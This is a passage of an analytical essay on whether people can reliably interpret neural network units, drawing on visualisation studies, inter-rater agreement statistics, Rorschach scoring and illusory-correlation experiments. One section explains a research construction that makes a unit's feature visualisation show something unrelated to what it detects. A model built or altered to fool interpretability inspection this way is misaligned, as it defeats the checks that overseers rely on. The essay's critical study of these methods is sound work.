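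To see how much this mattered, they repeated the task on two networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the least-activating photographs but replaced the nine top-activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which give little or no information about what excites the unit. If the task measured only how well participants understood what the unit responds to, they should then have scored 50 per cent. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50 scored 60.0 per cent and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32 scored 53.6 per cent, both clearly above chance.

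The difference between these baselines matters for comparing the networks. The 2023 study had put ResNet-50 ahead, at 83 per cent to 80. Subtracting each network's own baseline reverses the order, as Colin and colleagues pointed out (they give the second difference as 27 points):

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with top-activating photographs | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative photographs | 60.0% | 53.6% |
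| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The last row instead shows a near tie, with ResNet-50's tiny lead well within the uncertainty of the baselines. This row allows for the fact that a network with a baseline of 60 per cent can gain only 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6 per cent can gain 46.4. If people answer some trials by elimination and a share of the rest from knowledge of the unit, the right formula is *k* = (*p* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the baseline. With *b* = 0.5, this is the 2*p* − 1 used earlier. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the original ranking, but the reversed ranking depends on the method of correction.

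Elimination cannot explain all the results of the earlier studies. In one condition of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed a single top-activating image and no least-activating ones, so participants could not use elimination. Accuracy was about 65 per cent with a visualisation and 73 per cent with a photograph. People learned something from a single visualisation, but not much.

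The replacement task asks people to point. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. Two of these had learned from labelled photographs. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images so that others can adapt them to many uses. For each feature, participants saw a visualisation, nine top-activating photographs and heat maps showing where in those photographs the feature responded. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it to respond. (A second task asked for written descriptions and confidence ratings.)

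The score depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in a heat map of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and *m* the same share for the map's average value. The score is

*s* = *p* / (2*m*) if *p* is below *m*, and *s* = ½ + (*p* − *m*) / (2(1 − *m*)) otherwise.

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the brightest pixel scores 1. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but this is only roughly right. Random clicks would average 0.75 − *m*/2, where *m* is the share of pixels below the map's average, so they would score 0.4 if that share were 70 per cent. People also do not click at random, and someone who always clicked on the main object might score fairly well, as the main-object rule did in the task with covered squares.

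The median score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 86 for the larger of the two networks trained on labels and 80.3 for the smaller. CLIP and DINOv3 scored just under 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. When the researchers rescored the clicks with a different kind of heat map, the larger label-trained network still scored highest, but the smaller one scored below CLIP and DINOv3. The networks with higher scores tended to have features that responded in a small, well-defined area, but six networks is a small sample.

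These scores suggest that people with all three kinds of material usually have a fair idea of where a feature will respond. They do not measure how much the visualisation contributed, because everyone also saw the photographs and heat maps. A person can also know where a feature responds without knowing what it responds to. Someone who took unit 379 for a clock detector, for example, could click on the rim of a clock and score very well.

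### A picture of a donut for a unit that detects feathers

The experiments on people measure how well viewers read the pictures. *Don't trust your eyes* shows that the pictures don't have to reflect the unit's ordinary behaviour. It presents networks built so that the two are unrelated.

The construction starts with two units in the last layer of InceptionV1. One, *F*, responds to feathers, and the other, *D*, to donuts. The researchers trained a small classifier, *E*, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation at any stage of its production. This is easy because the two look so different, and *E* was right 99.49 per cent of the time on test images. They then added three units:

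*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

Here *k* is a very large number. When the input is a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero and *A* equals *F*. When the input is a visualisation, *E* is 0, so *C* is zero and *A* equals *D*. Unit *A* therefore responds to feathers whenever the input is a photograph, but anyone who visualises it sees an image of a donut.

The researchers used copies of this circuit to shuffle the visualisations of a whole layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small change, they could make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. A second method needs no classifier. Because visualisations usually activate units far more than photographs do, it adds units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. The researchers used this method to give all 512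 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

This matters to anyone inspecting a model trained by someone who may want to disguise it. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because nothing in ordinary training rewards a circuit that detects visualisations and sends them down a separate path. The researchers acknowledged this and looked for signs of a similar separation in an unaltered InceptionV1.

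The researchers used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category, and compared the activity that different images cause in the earlier layers. Two photographs of cats should cause more similar activity than a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane. If a visualisation of the cat unit shows what the network responds to in cats, it should cause activity similar to that caused by cat photographs. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity was about as low as between photographs from unrelated categories. It rose only in the last third.

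The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from other datasets, one of which contained none of the network's categories. Photographs of the same thing still caused much more similar activity, so the unfamiliarity of the images, at least to that degree, does not explain the result. But the check covers only last-layer units in one network, and a visualisation might cause unusual activity in the early layers and still show the right thing. Participants scored 82 per cent, which suggests that the visualisations gave them some information.

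Even when nobody has tampered with a unit, knowing its extremes may also reveal little about how it responds in between. Imagine a unit whose input is a single number from 0 to 1, with its lowest activation at 0 and its highest at 1. It might stay near its minimum until 0.5 and then climb, or climb almost to its maximum by 0.5 and stay there. The extremes are the same in both cases, but the activations at 0.5 are almost as different as they can be. Someone who knows only the extremes can guess halfway between the highest and lowest activation, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. *Don't trust your eyes* proves that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting activations from the extremes alone can guarantee a smaller error.

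That result concerns the worst case. It doesn't show how often training produces units that would fool a sensible reader. The paper says that finding out would require a much better understanding of what networks learn from realistic data.

### What synthetic pictures and photographs leave open

The premise of ambiguity is largely true for synthetic images. They do carry some information, since people who see them make better choices than people who see no images. But they rule out too few readings to settle what a unit does, and some of what the viewer sees comes from the penalty and the stopping point. They may be more informative for some units than others. *Don't trust your eyes* found that people did somewhat better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps away from a top-activating photograph, although another measure of the same kind of simplicity showed no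 relation. It advises using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm apparent findings.

Photographs leave less room for interpretation, at least near the top of a unit's range, where people in the 2020 experiments chose correctly more than nine times out of ten. They also show how the unit responds to the kind of image most people care about. However, they still show only the unit's extreme responses, so the mathematical argument applies to them too, and the sharp fall in accuracy at the 99th percentile suggests that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. Photographs also don't separate things that usually occur together. Nine photographs of birds are consistent with a unit that detects feathers, beaks or wings, and to find out which, someone has to test the unit on images such as a feather without a bird.

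## Whether independent readers agree

Nobody knows whether a second person would have sorted the photographs for unit 379 as Cammarata did. If other readers would have chosen a different label, "curve detector" reflects something about Cammarata as well as the unit. The experiments with two photographs do not settle this, because two people can make the same choice for different reasons.

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of answers that match, but a high percentage can hide a lot of disagreement.

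### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two readers look at the top-activating photographs for 100 units and sort the units into those with a clear meaning and those with none:

| | Second reader: clear | Second reader: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: clear | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First reader: none | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 85 units. However, both say "clear" so often that they would usually agree without looking at the photographs. If the first reader said "clear" at random for 88 per cent of the units and the second for 87 per cent, both would say "clear" for 76.6 per cent (0.88 × 0.87) and both would say "none" for 1.6 per cent (0.12 × 0.13). They would agree on about 78 per cent by chance.

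Cohen's kappa measures how far two readers got beyond this. With *p*(o) for the observed agreement and *p*(e) for the agreement expected by chance,

*κ* = ( *p*(o) − *p*(e) ) / ( 1 − *p*(e) ) = (0.8500 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above .6 as generally acceptable and above .8 as strong, so .31 is poor. Kappa is low because the readers rarely agreed on which units seemed to have no meaning. At least one reader said "none" for 20 units, but both did for only 5. If the readers had agreed on 43 clear units and 42 meaningless ones, with the same 15 disagreements, kappa would have been .70.

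This happens with real data too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four text-annotation studies in which fewer than 14 per cent of the labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85 per cent in all four, but Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance, was below .45.

For marks on a scale, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation. A common version divides the variance of the marks into three parts: *T*, the variance between the things people rate; *R*, the variance between strict and lenient raters; and *E*, everything else, including disagreements over particular cases. Then

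ICC = *T* / ( *T* + *R* + *E* ).

The intraclass correlation is the reliability of a single rater's marks. It depends on how much the units differ as well as on how consistent the raters are. Suppose *R* and *E* add up to 0.5. If the units vary widely in clarity and *T* is 2, the intraclass correlation is .80. If they are all about equally clear and *T* is 0.05, it is .09, although the raters are just as consistent.

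### Scoring the inkblots

For many years, psychologists accepted Exner's claim that every score in the Comprehensive System had an inter-rater reliability of at least .85. Later studies, which used kappa or intraclass correlations, found that only about half of the scores reached that level.

Lilienfeld and colleagues rely most on a study by Acklin and colleagues (2000). Two graduate students with at least three years' experience of the scoring system scored the answers of 20 patients and 20 people who were not patients. The median reliability across roughly 95 scores was in the low .80s in both samples, but the reliability of individual scores ranged from about .20 to 1.0, and about half fell below .85.

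Clinicians used several of the less reliable scores a great deal. The Schizophrenia Index had a reliability of .45 in one sample and .56 in the other. A score that is supposed to show self-control under stress had reliabilities of .53 and .68, and the percentage of answers that fit the blot badly had .62 and .66. Each sample had only 20 people, so any one of these figures could be fairly inaccurate, but the same scores were low in both samples.

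Acklin and colleagues considered any reliability above .60 acceptable. Lilienfeld and colleagues thought this too generous. A reliability of .60 may be enough for comparing groups in research, where scoring errors partly average out, but a clinic or court has to decide about one person. Lilienfeld and colleagues doubted that anyone should use scores with reliabilities below .80 for such decisions, and pointed out that the parts of a leading adult intelligence test all reach at least .90. I find this persuasive for the scores with reliabilities in the .50s and .60s, though the exact cut-off is a matter of judgement.

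Gregory Meyer, who later helped develop R-PAS, had reported more favourable results in a 1997 meta-analysis, with reliabilities from .72 to .96 and a median of .89. Wood and others objected that he had calculated them for "segments", which combine many scores. Meyer regarded this as an especially strict test. But the results of Acklin and colleagues showed that a segment could have excellent reliability even when some of the scores in it had poor reliability.

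Pooling can hide disagreement about a rare code, as a small example shows. Two scorers check 100 answers for a common code and a rare one. Each finds the common code in 50 answers, and they agree on 98 of the 100. Each finds the rare code in 4 answers, but they never find it in the same one. Kappa for the rare code is slightly below zero. Pooling all 200 decisions gives a kappa of .87, which would badly mislead anyone interpreting the rare code.

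The people in these studies also knew that someone would check their scoring. In 2000, the reliability of scoring in everyday practice was essentially unknown, and a study of people who had attended Exner's own workshops suggested that reliability might be a problem.

The later evidence is better. In *Clarifying Sound and Suspect Use of the Rorschach*, de Ruiter, Giromini and colleagues (2023) report a meta-analysis of four studies covering all 60 main variables of R-PAS. The average intraclass correlation was .89 (standard deviation .09), so agreement was high for most variables but probably fell below .80 for some. They conclude that trained evaluators score reliably, with a few exceptions. Meyer is a co-author, but the figures are for individual variables, which answers the objection to his earlier analysis.

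The paper also compares the Rorschach's reliability with that of other professional judgements. It averaged .84 for the Rorschach and a storytelling test, .66 for medical measures and .42 for judgements such as peer review. The ranking is rough because these averages mix different coefficients, and some are for single items while others are for totals. Still, it would be hard to argue today that poor scoring is the main problem with the Rorschach.

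### Codes and conclusions

Evaluators can agree on codes without agreeing on what the codes mean. According to de Ruiter and colleagues, experienced evaluators do tend to reach similar conclusions when they review the same record of a session. This is reassuring evidence of consistency, but we would expect people who learned the same rules of interpretation to agree whether or not the rules are right.

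With a neural network, a computer does the equivalent of the coding. The unit's response to a photograph is a number, and two laboratories that run the same network on the same photograph should get the same number. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about interpretation.

High agreement is also harder to reach when readers label units in a network. A Rorschach score typically adds up codes from more than 20 answers, so mistakes in different directions partly cancel out. De Ruiter and colleagues note that totals have higher agreement coefficients than the single items that go into them. A unit's label is usually a single judgement, so there are no other judgements to offset a mistake.

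### Voting on a label and writing one

An early study of human labels, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), used them to check Network Dissection, a method that labels units automatically by comparing their activity with a large collection of annotated images. Three people independently looked at the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and each wrote a short phrase. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one whose writer was most confident if the three did not agree. Other people then judged whether that phrase was valid, and only units that passed counted as interpretable.

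In the final step, raters saw 15 images with highlighted patches and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. They did not know whether a person or the program had written the phrase. On average, 76 to 91 per cent of the votes supported the human phrases, depending on the layer, compared with 37 to 71 per cent for the automatic ones.

The high figures for human phrases partly result from selection. The voting covered only the 882 of 1,376 units (64 per cent) with a phrase that had passed the earlier check. The procedure also removed disagreement between the original writers, because a confident phrase could win even if only one person had written it. Zhou and colleagues call the result "human consistency", but it measures whether people accept a phrase, and a person may accept several. For one unit, the human phrase was "horizontal lines" and the automatic one was "crosswalk",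 and someone looking at a set of crosswalks could reasonably vote for both.

Agreement looks much weaker when people write their own descriptions. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) collected three descriptions of each unit in seven networks, each from a different person who had passed a short qualification test. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) later compared them and found that descriptions of the same unit often did not match.

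The second paper also found a problem with measuring agreement in free text. Researchers usually convert each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists *u* and *v*, which is *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|) and equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. In a test in which every unit got the label "depictions", that label was more similar to the human descriptions than the labels from any of the real methods were. A generic word can apparently be fairly close to everything, so a fairly high similarity score does not show that two people have noticed the same thing.

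### Confidence and agreement

Colin and colleagues' free-text experiment used the same six networks and the same kinds of material as their clicking task. Participants wrote a short description of each feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For each network, the researchers chose about 300 features, spread evenly from those people had found easiest to locate to the hardest, and collected about three descriptions of each.

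Agreement is the average cosine similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the parts of the top-activating photographs where the feature responded most, measured with a separate model trained on images and text. Mismatched descriptions and images scored .19 for plausibility.

| Network | Agreement | Plausibility | Confidence |
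|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network trained on labels | .519 | .273 | 3.61 |
| Smaller network trained on labels | .493 | .274 | 3.43 |
| DINOv3 | .458 | .260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | .443 | .253 | 3.38 |
| CLIP | .440 | .266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv2 | .433 | .259 | 3.68 |

The agreement scores, unlike kappas, are not corrected for chance. Two unrelated descriptions of pictures usually have something in common, so a similarity of .5 is not halfway between chance and perfect agreement. "Dog head" and "dog fur" would also score as similar, although they are rival accounts of what a unit does. The differences between networks are more informative, because the researchers measured all six in the same way.

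People were most confident about DINOv2, in the last row, yet their descriptions of its features agreed least and were the second least plausible. Across models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (a rank correlation of .34) and agreement (.30). Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. I wouldn't put much weight on DINOv2's exact position, because the differences in confidence are small and plausibility depends on another model's judgement. But the weak correlations are a good reason to use a second reader even when the first is confident.

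Better images may increase readers' confidence more than their agreement. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described images of 100 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features, without knowing which of three methods had produced the images. They also scored how clear the shared meaning was, from 1 to 4. The people gave the best method an average of 2.92 and the other two 1.92 and 1.95. The descriptions also varied least for the best method, but their spread was only about 5 per cent smaller than for one of the other methods and 14 per cent smaller than for the other. Clarity and spread are measured on different scales, so they can be compared only loosely. The results do show that agreement about a feature depends on the images as well as on the feature.

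### Nine raters and a system that answers questions

The lowest published figures that might seem relevant come from Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They built a system that stores statistics about the parts of a network and answers questions such as "What does dimension 47 encode?" in ordinary language. Nine people rated its answers on five-point scales for seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and coherence.

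The average intraclass correlation for a single rater was .066 for answers about a network that generates faces and .060 for answers about a small image classifier. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was slightly below zero for both. Yet two raters' marks were within one point of each other 78.4 per cent of the time for the face generator and 75.9 per cent for the classifier.

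Chouman and colleagues interpret this as strong practical agreement. They think the coefficients are low mainly because experts are stricter than beginners, not because the raters disagree at random.

I don't think the figures support that. The average mark was about 4. Raters who ignored the answers could produce that average by giving 5 points 35 per cent of the time, 4 points 38 per cent, 3 points 20 per cent, 2 points 5 per cent and 1 point 2 per cent. Two such raters would give the same mark 31 per cent of the time and be within one point of each other 75 per cent of the time. The actual raters gave the same mark 32 per cent of the time, hardly more often than raters who ignored the answers.

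Differences in strictness do not explain much of the disagreement either. For the first network, experts gave an average of 3.76 and beginners 4.17. If the marks were spread out as in the example, this difference between groups would account for only about 4 per cent of the variance. The paper also reports Kendall's *W*, which measures how similarly raters rank the seven qualities and is unaffected by how strict or lenient they are. It runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and was .26 for one network and .08 for the other.

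More likely, most of the answers were about equally good, so raters had little besides their own tastes to distinguish them. In any case, the raters judged the quality of a system's answers and were not asked to interpret units themselves, so the study is not evidence that people disagree about what units mean.

### Why the figures differ so much

There is little direct evidence on whether independent readers agree about sparse autoencoder features, partly because some of the best-known human studies could not measure agreement. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 features from one language model, but only one rater judged each feature. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors inspected features together, so their judgements were not independent. The paper acknowledges that its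 method relies heavily on subjective judgement.

Existing agreement figures range from near zero to above .8, and much of that range comes from differences in what researchers asked readers to do. Two readers can more easily agree that a given interpretation is plausible than come up with the same one. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged whether given interpretations of 40 features were plausible and reached a kappa of .83.

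How common each answer is can matter just as much. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had nine online workers judge whether each image contained a clear, familiar thing such as a lizard. Individual answers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If two such workers make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 77 per cent of images. Their kappa will be .55 if half of the images contain a lizard, but only .05 if one in a hundred does, because almost all their "yes" answers will then be mistakes.

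Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing clearer features. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) rated features from 0 to 100 for interpretability. Randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features averaged 52.8, while features chosen for their influence on one task averaged 81.5. Although the second group wasn't chosen for being easy to read, a study that used only such features would overstate how interpretable the rest are. The paper also warns that a random sample of annotators would probably have disagreed more.

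Vague labels have a similar effect. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) looked at 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The experts had called 101 of them "plural nouns". Nearly three-quarters of the labels had three words or fewer. Two readers could easily agree to call a hundred features "plural nouns" without noticing any differences between the features.

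Luck also has a large effect on agreement figures in small studies. If the readers in the 100-unit example had agreed on "none" for two of the units they disagreed about, raw agreement would have risen from 85 to 87 per cent, and kappa from .31 to .44. A few decisions matter even more in a study with 40 features or 20 patients.

The choice of measure can make one set of results look good or mediocre. *C²R* (2026) had three people repeat a language model's work of predicting when features would be active, using 30 features. The people's predictions matched the model's 97.3 per cent of the time, but the interpretability scores calculated from those predictions had a correlation of only .74. (This is agreement between people and a model, which may differ from agreement among people.)

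There is currently better evidence that people score the Rorschach reliably than that they label neural network features reliably, partly because psychologists spent decades arguing about the Rorschach. A fair test of feature labels would have several people, working separately, label randomly chosen features, and would measure agreement in a way that counts "clock" and "curve" as different answers.

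### What agreement can rule out

If two readers give a unit incompatible labels, at most one of them is right. Suppose they agree on a share *p* of the units. Even if they are right every time they agree, and one of them is right every time they disagree, their average accuracy cannot be higher than

*p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2.

Readers who agree on 60 per cent of units can therefore be right about at most 80 per cent of them. The lizard workers agree on 77 per cent of images, so they can be right about at most 89 per cent, and they are right about 87 per cent. Low agreement is thus a real objection to a set of labels when the labels are incompatible, and not when they differ only in wording or level of detail.

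Agreement between readers doesn't guarantee any minimum level of accuracy. Readers can agree every time and always be wrong, like the two driving examiners who marked by the colour of the car. This can happen because they share stereotypes about what a network ought to detect. Even without shared stereotypes, they can make the same mistake if they see the same misleading material. Ten people who looked only at the top-activating photographs for unit 379 might all have written "clock". Giving each person a different set of photographs would guard against a chance peculiarity in one set, but all the sets would come from the same dataset, and most would probably contain clocks.

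## What readers bring to the material

Readers can agree on a wrong label because they have seen the same misleading material or because they share an expectation. In the 1960s the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman isolated the effect of expectation. They gave people material that lacked a link many people believed in, then asked which links they had found.

### Odd eyes and suspicious patients

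The Chapmans' 1967 study used the Draw-a-Person test, a projective test in which a clinician infers people's traits from the human figures they draw. The Chapmans first asked clinical psychologists which signs in a drawing went with which symptoms. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, in *Illusory Correlation*, report that 91 per cent linked atypical eyes to suspiciousness and 82 per cent linked a large or emphasised head to intelligence. Many earlier studies had looked for these links without finding them.

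The clinicians could have replied that they had seen the links in their own patients, so the Chapmans showed drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or that he worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans assigned these statements, which covered six symptoms from the clinicians' lists, to the drawings at random.

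The students could not have learned the link from this material, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 12 of 60 drawings have odd eyes. Each drawing carries two of the six symptoms, so "suspicious" appears on a third of them. If the symptom has nothing to do with eyes, it should appear on about 4 of the 12 drawings with odd eyes and 16 of the 48 with ordinary ones. A student who counted would find the same rate in both groups.

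The students nevertheless "found" the signs that the clinicians had named, such as odd eyes for suspiciousness and broad shoulders for manliness. The students had no clinical experience to rely on, and the drawings contained no such pattern. They most likely relied on ordinary associations, since most people already connect suspicion with staring eyes. The clinicians may have arrived at their signs in the same way.

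The Chapmans called this illusory correlation. Loren Chapman defined it as observers reporting a correlation between two classes of events that are unrelated, less closely related than reported, or related in the opposite direction.

The first students saw each drawing for 30 seconds. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, note that the effect was just as large when students went through the set once a day for three days, and when they could look at each drawing for as long as they liked. The effect also persisted when the evidence contradicted it. Ruscio (2006), in *The Clinician as Subject*, describes material in which suspicious people were less likely to draw large or exaggerated eyes. People who studied it still said they had learned that suspicious people were more likely to draw such eyes.

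### The same experiment with inkblots

In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the study with Rorschach answers and homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. They surveyed 32 experienced testers, most of whom relied on signs such as answers about feminine clothing, genitals, the anus or figures of uncertain sex. In earlier research, heterosexual men had given these answers just as often as homosexual men. The Chapmans then gave students cards that each showed a blot, an answer and two statements about the person who had supposedly given it. Across the cards, the answers were unrelated to homosexuality, but the students reported that the testers' favourite signs went with it.

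Two other signs had some support in research. Homosexual men were more likely to see a monster on the fourth card and a part-human, part-animal figure on the fifth. Hardly any of the testers mentioned these signs. The Chapmans made a set of cards on which the two signs always went with homosexuality, but the students missed them and again chose answers like feminine clothing. Neither group thought to look for a monster because nothing about it brings homosexuality to mind.

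The experiments show that a clinician's memory of seeing a sign work is poor evidence for it, because people report seeing such signs work whether or not they do. The experiments do not rule out that some Rorschach signs are valid.

Dowling and Graham found in 1976 that students with more training in a personality test reported more links that were not there. The test was the MMPI, a long questionnaire very unlike an inkblot test. They made up items that each paired the name of one MMPI scale with two of ten descriptions of behaviour, such as sleeping whenever possible. No description appeared more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates who had received only a short introduction to the test reported a link for six of the ten descriptions, while graduate students who had completed a course on it reported one for nine.

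Watts and colleagues conclude that the tendency does not necessarily decrease with clinical experience. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because one course is not the same as years of practice. The difference between six and nine is also hard to interpret, since the number of statistically significant links depends partly on group size. But there is no sign that the course reduced the tendency, and it may have strengthened it by teaching students what each scale is supposed to mean.

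### When the links are real

One objection to these experiments is that people who have to say which things go together may feel they ought to report something, and may report what sounds plausible without believing that they saw it. King and Koehler designed two experiments with this in mind, using handwriting analysis, which has very little value as a guide to personality.

In the first, 78 students spent 15 minutes with a casebook of 40 handwriting samples, each next to an invented personality profile. Half the students had a version with all the personality scores reversed, so that a writer who was modest in one casebook was egotistical in the other. The average judgements from the two versions still had a correlation of .83. If the students had based their judgements on the casebooks, the two sets should have been opposite, or at least unrelated. A separate group, who didn't know that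 the study concerned handwriting, had rated how close in meaning words such as "fast" and "impulsive" were. Those ratings accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the average judgements.

In the second experiment, King and Koehler gave 58 other students casebooks in which four features of the handwriting now had nearly perfect correlations with personality. In each casebook, two of these links matched the claims of handwriting analysts, such as large writing with egotism, and two contradicted them, such as large writing with modesty. Students who felt obliged to report links had real ones to report.

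On a scale where 4 was the strongest possible judgement, the students' judgements of three of the four features averaged 1.6 in the direction of the true link when it matched the analysts' claims, and 0.2 when an equally strong link contradicted them. The fourth feature was writing speed. In one casebook, fast writing was almost perfectly correlated with caution, yet the students who read it said that fast writers were impulsive, almost as firmly as the students whose casebook did link fast writing to impulsiveness.

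Speed had the strongest verbal association of the four features. The study's ten raters of the handwriting samples, who included King and Koehler, also agreed least about speed. King and Koehler suggest that the ambiguity left more room for expectation. The third premise of the critique predicts this, but a single feature is weak evidence for that premise.

Handwriting analysis also shows how such an illusion can produce agreement. King and Koehler cite a review in which analysts' interpretations of the same writing had an average correlation of .42, compared with .30 for people with no training. A shared vocabulary seems to be enough for readers to agree moderately well on interpretations that are mostly unfounded.

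### The four cells

An association can influence which links a reader looks for and how they interpret unclear cases, and it can make matching cases easier to remember. The faint curves that Cammarata at first missed for unit 379 were unclear cases.

The best-known mistake comes at the end, when people put the cases together. Any question about whether two things go together involves four kinds of case. For odd eyes and suspicion, they are:

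| | Odd eyes | Ordinary eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | *A* | *B* |
| Not suspicious | *C* | *D* |

Mata (2016), in *Judgment of Covariation*, reviews half a century of experiments on how people use such information. Asked which cells matter most, participants in two studies ranked *A* first, followed by *B*, *C* and *D*. Many people judge mainly by the size of *A*. A better strategy compares *A* + *D* with *B* + *C*, but this can also go wrong when one of the things is much rarer than its absence. The correct comparison is between two rates:

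*Δp* = *A* / (*A* + *C*) − *B* / (*B* + *D*).

*Δp* is zero when the two things are unrelated. In the invented set of 60 drawings, *A* is 4, *B* is 16, *C* is 8 and *D* is 32, so *Δp* is 4/12 − 16/48 = 0. A student who remembered only the four suspicious men with odd eyes could not tell that the two were unrelated.

Beyth-Marom suggested that the mistake may be worse when both variables are either present or absent, as a symptom is. Whether a unit fires and whether a text mentions a topic are variables of this kind.

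Clinicians at least meet some cases from the other cells of the table, even if they forget them. Ruscio gives the example of a specialist in multiple personality disorder who hears many patients describe childhood abuse. The specialist can easily recall these patients and, with some effort, those who described no abuse. But the specialist has not collected the same information about people without the disorder, and so knows only one row of the table.

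A reader of top-activating examples has less than that. Suppose a unit in a language model fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 snippets of text, and the 20 snippets on which it fires most strongly all mention law. The reader labels it "law". Now suppose that law comes up in 10,000 snippets and that the unit fires on 200 of them. The whole table is then:

| | Mentions law | Does not mention law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
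| Unit fires | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Unit is silent | 9,800 | 989,200 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The label covers only 20 per cent of the firings, and only 2 per cent of the snippets about law make the unit fire. The reader saw 20 snippets from the top left cell and none from the other three. Perfect memory and freedom from bias would not have helped, because the selection of examples had already removed the comparison cases.

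The label is only partly illusory, however. The unit is roughly 25 times more likely to fire on snippets about law (2 per cent) than on others (about 0.08 per cent). The correlation between its firing and legal content is still only about .06, because the unit is silent on nearly all the snippets about law and most of its firings are on other subjects. This fits the part of Chapman's definition that covers two things less closely related than the observer reports. The unit might respond to something narrower, such as numbered clauses, that is common in legal writing but also appears in recipes and assembly instructions.

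The reader's arithmetic can be perfectly sound. If someone draws *N* cases at random and *K* of them have some property, and every possible rate was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the rate is

(*K* + 1) / (*N* + 2).

A reader who sees 20 snippets, all about law, and applies Laplace's rule of succession would expect 21/22, or about 95 per cent, of the unit's firings to concern law. The true figure is 20 per cent. The rule fails here because it assumes a random sample, and these snippets were drawn from the unit's strongest firings.

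A label that describes only a unit's strong activations is reasonable if that limit is stated and the network makes little use of the weaker ones. A reader can check whether the label fits the strong activations by redrawing the table so that only activations above, say, half the maximum count as firing. The reader would still need the other cells, because if thousands of snippets about law don't activate the unit, "law" is too broad a description even of its strongest responses.

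### One neuron in several datasets

The numbers in the four cells also depend on the collection of text. If 90 per cent of its snippets mention law, 20 snippets chosen at random will all mention it about 12 per cent of the time. A reader might then write "law" for a unit that has nothing to do with it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. They looked at the sentences that activated individual neurons most strongly in several datasets. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset could suggest a single, simple meaning, while those from another dataset suggested a different one. The same thing happened with directions that span many neurons.

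"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. It recommends testing any proposed meaning on more than one dataset. BERT is very small and old by current standards, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in today's models or with sparse autoencoder features. But the reason for the advice still holds as long as people label features from the top examples in one dataset.

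This illusion differs from the Chapmans', whose students reported a pattern that was absent from the material. A reader of BERT's top sentences could describe a pattern that was really there, and be wrong only in assuming that it would hold elsewhere. Fewer preconceptions would have helped the students read the drawings, but BERT's readers needed more varied sentences.

### When an expectation helps

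Prior knowledge can also help a reader find the right interpretation. Someone who knows that early layers of image networks often contain curve detectors has good reason to think of curves when looking at a stack of clock images. A reader without that knowledge might never consider curves, just as the Chapmans' students never considered monsters.

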